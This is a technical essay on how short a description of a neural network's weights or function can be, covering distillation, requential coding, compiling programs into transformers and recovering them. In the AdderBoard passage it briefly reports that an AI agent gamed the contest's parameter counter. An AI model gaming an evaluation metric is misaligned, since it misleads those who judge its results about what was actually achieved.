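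Much of this correlation follows from the definitions. The prequential code measures the loss on labels that the network hasn't trained on yet. The regret per label is therefore the average loss on new examples over the course of training, minus the final training loss. The gap in loss is the final loss on new examples minus the same training loss. About half the labels are encoded by networks that have trained on roughly half the data or more, so the regret per label and the gap should be similar. The regret is a practical way to estimate the gap without a separate test set, but the correlation is weak evidence that description length explains generalization.

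### The price of running the recipe

Reading a weight file takes seconds, but recovering the weights from a recipe of seed, data and code means repeating the training. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. With 7 billion weights and 140 billion tokens, that is 6 × 10²¹ operations, or about 170 days on a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ per second. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, and Levin's version adds only its logarithm, here about 72 bits. Time-bounded complexity limits the running time, so the recipe may not count as a description if the limit is strict.

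Some recipes are much faster to run because they skip the search for good weights. In the evolutionary method of *Low Rank Factorizations are Indirect Encodings for Deep Neuroevolution* (2025), each new network is its parent plus noise from a seeded generator. After 1,000 generations with 32-bit seeds, the surviving network can be stored as 4 kB of seeds plus fixed code, whatever its size. The receiver adds up the noise without the training data and without testing any rejected networks. In *Kilobyte Models*, Dhayalkar (2026) instead trains a short list of numbers that a fixed, seeded formula expands into all the weights, so only the seed and the rounded list must be stored. These models were as accurate as the same networks quantized to a few bits per weight and took far fewer bytes.

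Someone who has only the finished weights may still be able to recover the seed, because training sometimes leaves a few weights at their starting values. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), the AI model Astra tried several million seeds per second and found the right one in two cases, after 0.3 and 1.2 billion attempts. In another task, it tried all 2³² possible 32-bit seeds without success. At 5 million attempts per second, searching all 64-bit seeds would take more than 100,000 years.

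## Does distillation into a student measure the complexity of the function?

Distillation trains a new network, the student, to give the same outputs as an existing network, the teacher. A recipe of seed, data and code reproduces the teacher's weights exactly, including everything in them that doesn't affect the function, but distillation uses only the teacher's outputs. Two teachers that compute the same function therefore provide the same training signal, even if their weights differ in the order of the units, cancelling pairs or useless digits.

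For a classifier, the teacher maps an input x to class probabilities p_T(x), and the student maps it to p_S(x). Training the student minimizes the average of KL(p_T(x)‖p_S(x)) over a set of inputs. The inputs need no labels, because the teacher's outputs are the targets. Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil used this idea in 2006 to compress ensembles of thousands of simple models into a single network.

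A small student that matches its teacher is a short description of what the teacher does. Suppose a 1 GB teacher and a 1 MB student agree on 99% of photographs. Then the student's 8 million bits, plus the code that runs it, describe the teacher's answers on photographs with a 1% error rate. As with quantization, K(f) for the teacher's exact function may be far larger, because the two networks can differ on other inputs.

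The choice of inputs therefore matters. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) describes distillation as raising a lower bound on the information that the two networks' predictions share:

I(p_T; p_S) ≥ H(p_T) + average of log p_S,

where H(p_T) is the entropy of the teacher's predictions and the average is over the teacher's answers. On a fixed set of real inputs H(p_T) is constant, so the bound rises only when the student matches the teacher better. If engineers blend pairs of images to get more inputs, the teacher becomes less certain and H(p_T) goes up. The bound then rises too, but the increase reflects the teacher's confusion about unfamiliar images and gives the student nothing useful to learn.

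### Students that fail to match

A small student's failure to reproduce a teacher's function doesn't necessarily mean that the function is complex. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) found that students disagreed most with the largest teachers, and put this down to the students' lower capacity.

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, tested this explanation by giving the student the same architecture as the teacher. A perfect student then exists, since it could have the teacher's weights. Distillation worked with LeNet-5, a small image network. The teacher had trained on only 200 handwritten digits and got about 15% of test images wrong. Given enough unlabelled images, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images, so it must have copied most of the teacher's mistakes.

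Agreement between student and teacher on test images stayed below 80% for ResNet-56, a deeper network, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. A smaller ResNet didn't match its teacher even on the images used for distillation, agreeing on 79% of them after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000.

To find out why the student matched the teacher poorly, Stanton and colleagues started it at a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, the trained student still matched poorly. At 37.5%, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Starting from the teacher's initial weights made no difference. The student had enough capacity to match the teacher, but ordinary training didn't find the right weights.

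Agreement between student and teacher also needs a control, because any two networks that each classify 95% of images correctly must agree on at least 90% of them. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained other students on a different teacher, and these often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did. When that happens, a short code for the student mostly describes how to classify the images and may contain little that is specific to the first teacher.

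A student can fail to learn even a function with a very short description. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a parity task with 100 inputs, each 1 or −1, where the answer depends on the product of six of them. Specifying those six takes about 30 bits, and the rest of the program is one line. The teacher had 50,000 hidden units per layer and the student had 100.

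The student trained for a million steps on an unfinished version of the teacher and then switched to the finished one. It learned the task perfectly when the unfinished version came from 10.2 million steps into the teacher's training, in the middle of the teacher's sudden rise in accuracy, but not when it came from 9.7 or 10.8 million steps.

Midway through training, the teacher's outputs were correlated with each of the six relevant inputs separately, so a student could use them to identify those inputs. The finished teacher's outputs lack these correlations because a parity is uncorrelated with any single input. The number of examples needed to learn a k-bit parity of d inputs from the finished teacher grows at least like dᵏ⁻¹, just as it does for learning from labels. For d = 100 and k = 6, that is 10 billion, ignoring constants. Panigrahi and colleagues proved that this limit does not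 apply to learning from the unfinished teacher. The target function is equally simple either way, so how hard it is for a student to learn does not measure its description length.

### Passing the student's guarantee back to the teacher

A successful student can be useful even if nobody intends to run it. Hsu, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization bounds via distillation*, used the simplicity of a student g to bound the test error of its teacher f. Their starting point is

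error of f ≤ 2 · E[distance] + 2 · E[1 − p_g(correct class)].

The distance between networks f and g on an input is the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities. When f gives the wrong answer, it assigns a probability of at least 1/2 to the wrong classes, so its error on new data is at most twice the average probability it assigns to them. On each input, that probability is at most the probability g assigns to the wrong classes plus the distance. If g assigns them 0.05 on average over new data and the average distance is 0.02, the error of f is at most 2 × (0.05 + 0.02) = 0.14, or 14%.

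The last term involves only g, so a generalization bound for simple networks can estimate it from the training set. The distance is harder to estimate because it requires new inputs, though not labels, just like the rate of disagreement between a network and its compressed copy. These inputs can be generated in as large a number as available compute allows, and the bound then considers the complexity of f relative to this larger number instead of the size of the training set.

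Hsu and colleagues generate half the extra inputs uniformly at random and the other half by adding noise to training inputs. If the density of real inputs is everywhere at most r times the density of these artificial inputs, the distance on real inputs is at most r times the distance measured on the artificial ones. Under a smoothness assumption, r approaches 4 as the number of training examples grows.

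The correction to r shrinks much too slowly for photographs. Apart from a logarithmic factor, it shrinks at best like n^(−1/(d+2)), where d is the number of values per input. For CIFAR-10, d = 3,072 and n = 50,000, so this factor is 0.996 and the correction has barely shrunk. A separate supply of real unlabelled photographs would give r = 1, an option that Hsu and colleagues mention but don't pursue.

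In their experiments, the student started as an exact copy of the teacher. Training then minimized the distance plus a penalty on a complexity measure based on the sizes of the weights, and the penalty doubled each round. The teachers were small ResNets with test errors of 6.7% on CIFAR-10 and 0.8% on MNIST. Standard theory gave an upper bound of about 10¹⁵ on the gap between their training and test errors. Distillation lowered this bound by a factor of nearly 10¹⁰ before the errors changed noticeably.

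A limit of 10⁵ is still vacuous, but the comparisons between networks are more informative. Hsu and colleagues trained networks with 64, 256 and 1,024 units per layer on MNIST and compared their margins (the correct class's lead over the runner-up) after dividing them by the complexity measure. These margins differed greatly between the three widths before distillation but were nearly the same afterwards. The students had as many weights as their teachers, so distillation had removed complexity that came only from the width. When 25% of the training labels were shuffled, the margins after distillation shrank sharply, as expected if the network has to memorize those labels.

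Starting from a copy of the teacher avoids the optimization failures that Stanton and colleagues found. But the method then needs the teacher's weights, even though the distance depends only on the outputs.

### A bound on the student's generalization gap

Li and He (2026), in *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation*, go in the other direction and bound the student's generalization gap using the teacher's:

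student's gap ≤ teacher's gap + σ√(2K_n).

The student's gap is its expected loss on real data minus its loss on the training inputs with the teacher's labels. σ measures how much the teacher's gap varies between training runs. K_n is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of a teacher-labelled dataset and the student trained on it, and the joint distribution of a real dataset and the teacher trained on it.

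Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, there are n = 10,000 examples, and replacing one of them changes the trained teacher's loss by at most 1/n on any input. Then σ is at most 0.015, so a K_n of 50 nats adds at most 0.15 to the gap. A companion result bounds the student's gap from below by c times the teacher's gap minus K_n/η, where c and η depend on how the teacher's gap varies. So when the teacher generalizes badly, a student can do much better only if its training differs substantially from the teacher's.

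The divergence splits into one part for the change of labels and another for the change of training method. In a worked example with linear networks and Gaussian noise, Li and He trace these parts to the teacher's prediction errors, the student's limited capacity and differences in the spread of the two networks' weights. The contribution from limited capacity grows in proportion to n, so the penalty doesn't vanish with more data.

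The "distillation divergence" K_n compares two training procedures and is not the length of a code for the teacher's function. It is infinite if the student can learn functions that the teacher's training never produces, which would normally happen with a smaller architecture. Li and He avoid this problem in the linear example by adding noise to the student's weights. They report no experiments.

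### A student that generates its own training data

None of these results gives a short code for the student. Qiu and colleagues construct one in *Requential Coding*. A prequential code has to transmit the exact training data, but a student can learn from any random sample from its teacher. Relative entropy coding can send such a sample in few bits when the receiver already has a model similar to the teacher.

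The sender has the teacher and the student. The receiver has only the student. They proceed as follows:

1. They agree on the student's starting weights, the training procedure and a random seed.
2. The student and the seed determine a numbered list of proposals, each a batch of text or images drawn from the student's own predictions. Both sides can generate the same list.
3. The sender uses the teacher's probabilities to select one proposal, with a rule that makes the selected batch a random sample from the teacher.
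4. The sender transmits the number of that proposal.
5. The receiver regenerates the proposal, and both sides train the student on it. They then return to step 2 with the updated student.

Suppose each batch is a single symbol, and in one step the student gives a, b and c the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, while the teacher gives them 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The seed supplies the proposals and an increasing series of random times, on average one unit apart. Each proposal's score is its time multiplied by the student's probability and divided by the teacher's, and the proposal with the lowest score is chosen.

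| Proposal | Symbol | Time | Student's probability / teacher's | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0.4 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 2 | c | 1.1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 3 | b | 1.5 | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | a | 2.7 | 2 | 5.40 |

No later proposal can score below 1.35, because the ratio is at least 1/2 and the times keep growing. The sender therefore transmits the number 3, and the receiver regenerates b.

The rule, which Li and El Gamal published in 2018, selects each symbol with the teacher's probability. Proposals of b arrive at an average rate of 1/4 per unit of time. Halving their times doubles the rate to 1/2, which is the teacher's probability for b. Doubling the times for a lowers its rate from 1/2 to 1/4. Each symbol's scores therefore arrive at a rate equal to the teacher's probability for it, and this is also the probability that the symbol has the lowest score.

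The method is inefficient for a single symbol. The code that Qiu and colleagues use for whole numbers takes 4 bits to send the number 3, whereas a code built for the teacher would send the symbol in 1.5 bits on average. The method is more efficient for large batches. If the teacher gives a batch 2ᵏ times the probability that the student does, the winning proposal's number is typically around 2ᵏ, which takes about k bits to write. The average of k over the teacher's samples is KL(teacher‖student).

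In the example the KL divergence is 0.25 bits per symbol, so a batch of 500,000 independent symbols takes about 125,000 bits, plus at most 39 bits of overhead. Prequential coding, which would send the same batch with a code built for the student, takes 875,000 bits.

Over T training steps, with teacher Q_t and student P_t at step t, the expected message length is at most

Σ [ KL(Q_t‖P_t) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(Q_t‖P_t)) + 5.21 ].

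This formula includes neither the number of weights nor the entropy of the data. If the data are fair coin tosses and both networks predict 50% heads, the KL divergence is zero and each batch takes only a few bits, however many tosses it contains.

### Choosing a teacher

The teacher can change at every step, and the receiver never needs it. Qiu and colleagues train the teacher on real data alongside the student. Both have the same architecture and starting weights, so the KL divergence between their predictions starts at zero. A finished teacher's predictions would be far from the student's at the start, so each step would take many bits.

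They shorten the code further in two ways. First, they average the teacher's weights over recent steps, which removes random fluctuations that the student would otherwise have to follow. Second, they occasionally reset the teacher to a copy of the student, then train it on real data until its loss returns to its level before the reset. The student isn't updated during this training, so it adds no bits. The new teacher is usually closer to the student than the old one was. The first reset comes after 100 steps and each later one after 1.5 times as many.

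### How short are the codes?

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on transformers with 100 million weights, trained on 2 billion tokens of web text or images. It used roughly 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than prequential coding. The total code length stayed below 4 bits per weight, or 50 MB, on all three datasets. It was also below the estimate obtained by subtracting the data's code length from the prequential code. Finzi and colleagues found that this estimate was typically several times larger than the requential code, but that the two correlated well across datasets.

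For language models trained on 20 tokens per weight, roughly the best ratio for a fixed computing budget, the requential code takes about 1 bit per weight. A model with a billion weights therefore takes about 125 MB to describe, compared with 2 GB for a 16-bit file.

On web text, with models of up to a billion weights, the code length needed to reach the smallest model's final loss fell as the number of weights grew, and dropped well below 1 bit per weight. Quantization can't produce codes this short, because each stored weight takes at least one bit. Larger networks learn more from each token, so they need less information from the teacher to reach a given loss.

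Ensembles behave similarly. Qiu and colleagues trained one, two, four or eight networks of 77 million weights each and averaged their predictions. All members learned from the same stream of messages. Larger ensembles needed fewer bits to reach the final loss of a single network, even though the ensemble of eight has eight times as many weights.

These codes give better generalization bounds. With 20 tokens per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, the largest added term in the token-level bound for language models is about 1.5 nats at 4 bits per weight and 0.38 nats at 1 bit. For models trained on 20 tokens per weight, Qiu and colleagues' bound was tighter than one for 4-bit quantization, even though they generously assumed that rounding caused no loss of accuracy. Their bound also improved with model size.

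On web text split into single characters, with 2 billion training tokens, the bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. Random guessing among the 96 characters gives 4.56 nats. At 20 tokens per weight, the guaranteed maximum gap between training and test loss was 0.26 nats for the largest of these models. The code length per weight fell roughly as a power law on the other two datasets, and if that continues, the guaranteed maximum gap will eventually vanish. The power-law fit uses only the five largest models on each dataset.

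The bound also changes when training data is repeated. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model for several passes over 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling, but the code grew fast enough to make the bound worse after about one pass. A 4-bit weight file would have stayed the same size throughout.

Finally, they compared models that were each trained on 5 billion tokens of a different kind of data. Random strings and endlessly repeated strings gave very short requential codes, images gave much longer ones, and text gave the longest. The prequential codes for text, images and random strings were similar. The requential code is therefore a better measure of what a network learns from data, which Finzi and colleagues call epiplexity. It still depends on the network and the training method as well as the data.

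### Whose complexity is it?

The code describes the student, which only approximates the teacher. This matters when the aim is to describe a network that already exists, because the two can still differ in rare cases when their average KL divergence is low. Suppose the teacher has memorized a password and generates it on average once in 10 billion tokens. A student trained on 2 billion tokens from the teacher has an 82% chance of never seeing it.

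The experiments also train the student differently from the theory. Selecting proposals takes far too long, so Qiu and colleagues drew each batch directly from the teacher and added up the KL divergences to get the code length. This takes about 2.33 times the arithmetic of ordinary training. With ideal random numbers, both procedures produce any given student with the same probability, so the average code lengths and the generalization bounds also apply to the experiments. But there are far more possible teacher samples than short messages, so the particular student in an experiment usually has no message of that length, even though a student built from messages would be statistically indistinguishable from it.

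Sending a real message would take a number of proposals that grows like 2^KL. At 0.05 bits per token, a batch of 524,288 tokens has a KL divergence of about 26,000 bits, and no computer could go through 2^26,000 proposals. Splitting the batch into blocks of 200 tokens reduces this to about 1,000 proposals per block, but the limit on the message length is then 22 bits per block instead of 10. The receiver only has to regenerate the selected proposals and train on them, which takes little more computation than an ordinary training run.

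The code can also be much longer than necessary to describe the student. Every message adds to the total, so if the student learns something and later forgets it, the bits for it remain in the code even though the final function no longer depends on them. Qiu and colleagues consider removing forgotten information an important open problem.

### Fewer weights or fewer bits?

People usually call a student small when it has few weights, which makes sense if the aim is to save memory or time. The billion-weight model with a 125 MB description still takes up 2 GB when it runs at 16 bits per weight.

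The number of weights is a poor measure of a function's complexity. On the parity task, a student with one hidden layer of 100 units would have about 10,000 weights, but its function can be described in about 30 bits plus a line of code. Hsu and colleagues made networks simpler without removing any weights, and the ensembles became easier to describe as they got larger.

Some engineers already measure model size in bytes. The blog post *Parameter Golf* describes a competition that OpenAI started in March 2026 to train the best language model that fits into 16,000,000 bytes, with ten minutes of training on eight graphics chips. Competitors could choose between, for example, 8 million weights at 16 bits each and 32 million at 4 bits.

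Comparing code lengths in bits is fair only if the decoders are comparable. A larger network's requential code may be shorter partly because its decoder does more computation. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a large model could help encode a small model's training data, which might also shorten the small model's code. Some of the apparent simplicity of large networks may therefore come from this extra computation rather than from the functions they learn.

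## Can short programs be recovered from weights or compiled into them?

A student network is still a list of weights, and usually nobody can tell from them what it computes. A short piece of ordinary code that gives the same outputs as the network is more direct evidence that the function is simple, because the code's length is easy to count. Some researchers translate code into weights, and others try to recover code from trained weights.

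### Three lines of code as weights

In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed the programming language RASP so that each of its operations matches something a transformer can do. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. For each position, "select" determines which positions to read from, and "aggregate" averages the values there. Select and aggregate together correspond to an attention head, one of the parallel parts of an attention layer.

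Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler from RASP to transformer weights. Their main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The compiler reserves separate slots for each variable in the vector that the network carries at every position. Here the vector has 14 slots. Twelve hold the input (which letter this is, which position, and a constant 1), and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs, which start at 0. Slightly simplified, the three lines then become these weights:

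1. One ReLU unit in an MLP has an incoming weight of 1 from the slot for the letter x and an outgoing weight of 1 to is_x. It writes a 1 wherever the letter is x.
2. A matrix sets how strongly position i attends to position j. The entry is a large number, say 100, if j is at most i, and 0 otherwise. Attention shares are proportional to e raised to these scores, so all positions up to i get equal shares and later ones get practically nothing.
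3. Another matrix sets what the attention head copies. Its only non-zero entry reads is_x and adds the average to frac_prevs.

For the input "xacx", is_x is 1, 0, 0, 1. At the last position, the head weights each value by 1/4 and outputs their sum, 1/4 + 0 + 0 + 1/4 = 1/2.

The weights can take up far more space than the program. For inputs of up to 1,000 letters, the matrix in step 2 has 500,500 non-zero entries, while the program still has three lines. K(w) and K(f) are both at most the combined length of the program and the compiler, plus a constant and the few bits needed to state the maximum input length. The compiler is the same for every program.

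Compiled weights are easy to recognise because most of them are zero, but weights without this pattern can compute the same function. Lindner and colleagues trained a projection that compressed the 14 slots into 6 dimensions, and the network performed the task just as well. A compressed version of a sorting program was also almost perfectly accurate, but its intermediate results differed from those of the compiled network. It seems to store each item's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled network uses one slot per position. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method for giving compiled transformers weights with the same statistical distribution as those of trained transformers.

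### Adding loops

RASP has no loops, and Tracr's MLPs can need a table entry for every combination of values. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) removes both limits. All its layers can share weights, so each layer is one round of a loop, and the MLP stores only the rules that the program uses. ALTA needs 1,000 hidden units to check whether a 10-letter string is one of 1,000 listed words, while a full table would need 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion.

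One of their programs computes the parity of a string of zeros and ones. Every position has a parity bit, which starts as the input bit, and a "done" flag, which is initially on only at the first position. In each layer, attention heads copy the parity bit and flag from each position's left neighbour. If the neighbour's flag is on and the position's own flag is off, the position flips its parity bit when the neighbour's is 1, then turns on its own flag. For the input 1, 0, 1, the parity bits are 1, 1, 1 after one layer and 1, 1, 0 after two. The last bit is 0 because the input contains an even number of ones.

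A single hidden unit can carry out one rule of this program. For example, one rule applies when the position isn't done, the neighbour is, the position's parity is 0 and the neighbour's is 1. The unit has a weight of 1 from each of the four matching slots and a bias of −3, so it outputs 1 if all four conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Its outgoing weights add 1 to the slot for "parity is 1" and subtract 1 from the slot for "parity is 0". A seven-rule version of the program handles strings of any length if the network has enough layers.

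Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, compile programs with loops into ordinary ReLU networks. These networks can't reuse a layer, so each iteration of a loop needs its own copy of the loop's layers. This makes the weight file very large, but the description stays short if the code stores a repeated block once, along with the number of repeats. For a program with L statements, V variables and no value above B, the description's length is at most proportional to L³V² ln B.

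This leads to a guarantee about learning. Suppose someone draws n random numbers between 1 and N, labels each as prime or not, and picks the network with the shortest code that gets every label right. Its error rate on new numbers is at most about (ln N)/n, ignoring constants. Always answering "not prime" has an error rate of about 1/ln N, so the network is better once n is well above (ln N)², which is about 190 for N = 1 million. Nobody has to design the network to detect primes, but the theorem doesn't explain how to find it.

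### A short solution that training missed

In their 2025 work on universal codes for transformers, Shaw and colleagues tested whether training finds such a solution. They trained 42-layer transformers on parity using 100,000 strings of up to 20 bits, then tested them on strings of 21 to 40 bits. The training objective was the total code length, with noisy weights and a Gaussian mixture as the prior over weights. For comparison, they compiled a parity program with ALTA and measured the resulting weights with the same code. All three networks in the table got every training example right.

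| Starting weights | Objective | Weights (bits) | Training labels (bits) | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | Code length | 870 | 0 | 100% |
| Random | Code length | 2.8 million | 240 | 60.4% |
| Random | Training loss only | – | 25 | 56.4% |

Sending the 100,000 labels without a model would take 100,000 bits. The network trained from random weights gave a message 28 times as long, while the compiled weights gave one less than a hundredth as long. The objective therefore favours the compiled weights, and training failed because the optimizer did not find them. With a simpler optimizer, the weights still took 2.4 million bits and the labels another 158,000, more than the labels would take without a model.

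In a smaller experiment that suggests a cause, Shaw and colleagues trained a tiny network to copy four bits, and the mixture of bell curves collapsed into a single peak. The compact hand-made solution needs several narrow peaks so that common weight values get short codewords. The researchers didn't explore starting values exhaustively, so a better search may well exist.

The trained function could be simple despite the 2.8 million bits. In the ALTA experiments, transformers trained in the ordinary way could handle some strings longer than any training example, but they failed on strings with more ones than any training example had. A network would behave like this if it counted the ones and looked up the count's parity in a table that ended at 20. That program is also short, at 31 rules in ALTA, and it fits the training data perfectly. Training may have favoured it because it needs only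 one layer of computation, whereas the seven-rule program needs about one per bit of the string.

The seven-rule program can be learned with more help. Shaw and colleagues compiled the attention weights and trained only the MLP, showing it the correct result of every intermediate step. The network then worked at every length they tested. When training used only the final answers, it produced a different function, even though one that needs fewer rules in ALTA fitted the same data.

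### How few numbers does addition take?

Papailiopoulos runs AdderBoard, a contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers. In April 2026 the records were 10 parameters for a network with weights set by hand and 62 for a trained one, though *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) had already described a trained network with 57. In October, *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reported that an AI agent had designed a five-parameter network in eight minutes for $1.05. The network added all 10,010 test pairs correctly.

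Zarechnev cut the network from 242 parameters to 57 by finding regularities in trained weights and building them into the architecture. For example, the ten digits lie evenly spaced on an arc of a circle, so three numbers replace a table of 20. The network also uses one matrix of ten numbers for three different purposes. Training needed extra examples with long carries, such as 9,999,999,999 + 1, which random sampling almost never produces. With many such examples, a 74-parameter version succeeded from all three random starts, while a similar network trained with the earlier recipe succeeded from about one in ten.

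Zarechnev compares the 57-parameter network with hand-made networks of 36 to 40 parameters and calls the difference a "discoverability gap", meaning the extra parameters needed when gradient descent has to find the solution. Later hand-made records widened this gap, but the contest's counting rules make them hard to interpret. The rules count each distinct number once, even if the network reuses it, and exclude fixed position codes. In the five-parameter network, the position code repeats every 11 positions. Matching digits of the two numbers are 11 positions apart, so the code lines them up without adding to the parameter count.

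Five parameters at 32 bits each take only 160 bits, but much of the addition algorithm is in the architecture, which must also be counted in the description length. A contest on parameter count rewards moving information from the weights into the surrounding code. Ganesan reports that the agent gamed the parameter counter in its next session.

### Reading modular addition out of the weights

Nanda and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned to add two numbers modulo 113, one of the tasks on which networks grok. The network represents each number a by the cosine and sine of 2πka/113, as a point on a circle, for a few values of k. It combines the two points with the trigonometric addition formulas. Each candidate answer c then gets a score that is roughly a weighted sum of

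cos( 2πk(a + b − c)/113 )

over these values of k. Every term is 1 when c is the correct answer. A single k wouldn't be reliable, because the runner-up would score 0.998. With the five values that Nanda and colleagues found (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and equal weights, the correct answer scores 5 and no other scores more than 2.6.

We can compare several descriptions of this network's answers. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) gives about 220,000 parameters for a similar transformer with modulus 97. Changing the modulus to 113 adds only a few thousand.

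| Description | Bits |
|---|---|
| Weight file at 32 bits per weight | 7,000,000 |
| Table of all 12,769 answers | 87,000 |
| The same table, using a + b = b + a | 44,000 |
| The Python code "lambda a,b:(a+b)%113" | 160 |

The table takes 113² × log₂ 113 bits, since each answer is one of 113 numbers. The line of code has 20 characters of 8 bits each. Even with a few hundred bits added for the surrounding definitions, the code is more than a hundred times shorter than the table and more than ten thousand times shorter than the weights.

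Here the match is easy to prove by running the network on all 12,769 pairs, which takes almost no time. The network is small, and *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) reports a training time of 3.7 minutes on one graphics chip for the same set-up. If every answer is right, the line of code describes the answers completely. The reverse-engineering explains how the weights produce the answers, but the upper bound on the answers' complexity doesn't depend on it. The code describes only the top-scoring answer for each pair, and the exact probabilities that the network gives to all 113 candidates may take many more bits to describe.

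### Automatic recovery

Reverse-engineering by hand is slow, and several groups have tried to automate it or make it unnecessary. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers under constraints that let them convert the finished weights directly into a readable program. Variables can take only a limited set of values, and attention must pick definite positions. Because the constraints ensure that the result is readable, it doesn't show whether ordinary training also produces programs. Michaud and colleagues (2024) converted the internal states of small recurrent networks into integers or bits, searched for formulas that describe how the states change at each step, and wrote the result as Python code. This worked on 32 of 62 tasks.

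Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, recovered programs from small GPT-2-style transformers trained in the ordinary way. Earlier decompilers had worked on networks that came from Tracr, whose weights have a known structure. The new method has two steps:

1. Rewrite the network as a program in a dialect of RASP. There is a variable for every path that information can take through the layers. If the network's normalization layers can be replaced by linear ones without changing its behaviour, the program gives exactly the same outputs for every input.
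2. Remove every part whose removal hardly changes the predictions, and replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with simple operations from a library where possible.

On the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, the first step turned a one-layer network into a program of 56 lines and a four-layer network into one of 16,201,616 lines. The second step reduced both programs to the same three lines. The resulting program averages over all letters so far to get the frequency of each, uses the frequencies as scores, and predicts the letter with the highest score.

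Huang and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 51 to 150. They counted a recovery as successful if the program matched the network on at least 90% of random strings of up to 150 symbols. A match required the same prediction at every position where the network had learned to make one.

Among tasks where at least one network generalized to longer strings, recovery succeeded for all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of the 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule). It failed for every task where no network generalized this way. This fits an earlier conjecture that transformers generalize to longer inputs when a short RASP program solves the task.

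A failed recovery is weak evidence that a function is complex. One group of tasks used brackets nested up to a maximum depth. The method worked for depths 2, 4 and 12. It failed for depth 3, whose rule is no harder to state, because that network's normalization layers couldn't be made linear.

The number of lines also doesn't measure a program's code length, because a single line can contain a whole matrix of learned numbers or an MLP that nothing in the library could replace. The recovered sorting program has one such MLP, and Huang and colleagues worked out what it does by looking at sample inputs and outputs. The three-line program that finds the most frequent letter uses only simple library operations, so its code length is short too.

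### What does a match on tested inputs prove?

The decompiler's first step produces an exact but enormous program, which the second step replaces with a short one that has passed a test only on samples. Like a quantized network that sometimes disagrees with the original, the short program describes typical behaviour and may give no useful upper bound on K(f) for the exact function.

A transformer can get a perfect score on a large test and still make errors on other inputs. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, asked how many examples it takes to single out the correct function among all those that transformers of a given size can compute. One extra attention head, with a slightly wider internal vector, is enough to make that number impractically large.

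The proof uses t of the input bits. For each of the 2ᵗ patterns of these bits, the extra head can detect the pattern and force a fixed answer. The resulting network is wrong on some inputs with that pattern and gives the same answers as before on all other inputs. One test example contains only one pattern, so it can expose at most one of these faulty networks. Ruling them all out takes at least 2ᵗ examples, or about a trillion for t = 40.

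Ordinary training can produce similar faults by accident. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained transformers to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers was correct, with 150 networks each for 8-bit, 10-bit and 12-bit numbers. Each network had to pass checks on up to 20,000 pairs of numbers in training and up to 20,000 more in validation. The checks for each pair covered the correct sum and every one-bit change to it. On a much larger held-out set, 1 of the 8-bit networks, 10 of the 10-bit networks and 44 of the 12-bit networks still made errors. No two of the ten faulty 10-bit networks made the same error. Finding all ten with 95% probability would take 3,010,601 random examples, which is 96% of the held-out set.

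Rare errors may add little to the description length. The median faulty 10-bit network made five errors on about 3.1 million held-out examples. The addition rule and a list of those errors describe all its answers on the held-out set, and specifying which five examples it got wrong takes about 101 bits. But nobody has listed any errors it may make outside that set.

The AdderBoard test covers a far smaller share of the possible inputs. There are 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits. If a network that wasn't tuned to the test adds 10,000 random pairs correctly, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.03%, which still allows 3 × 10¹⁶ wrong sums. A carry that starts in the last digit and runs through all the others occurs in about one pair in 2 billion. A network that got every such sum wrong would almost always pass the random part of the test, so Papailiopoulos adds ten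 special cases that include the longest carries.

For networks this small, we can show that the function is simple without recovering a program. At 32 bits each, the 57 trained parameters take 1,824 bits. This number plus the length of the architecture's code is an upper bound on K(f), even if the network adds some numbers incorrectly. A recovered program is more useful for a large network, but proving that the program and the network agree on every input is also much harder.

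### Do the toy results say anything about large models?

Researchers chose nearly all these tasks because a short program was known to solve them. The success rates therefore show how often training finds such a program and how often a decompiler can extract it, but not how many of the tasks that large models perform have short programs.

Huang and colleagues consider it unlikely that a simple RASP program could express a whole language model, because the training data vary so much. An equivalent program would also have to contain all the facts and passages the model has memorised, which could take gigabytes. The languages are also poorly suited to the task. Language models output probabilities, but ALTA has little support for numerical calculation and none for probabilistic outputs. Lindner and colleagues don't expect anyone to compile a full language model with Tracr.

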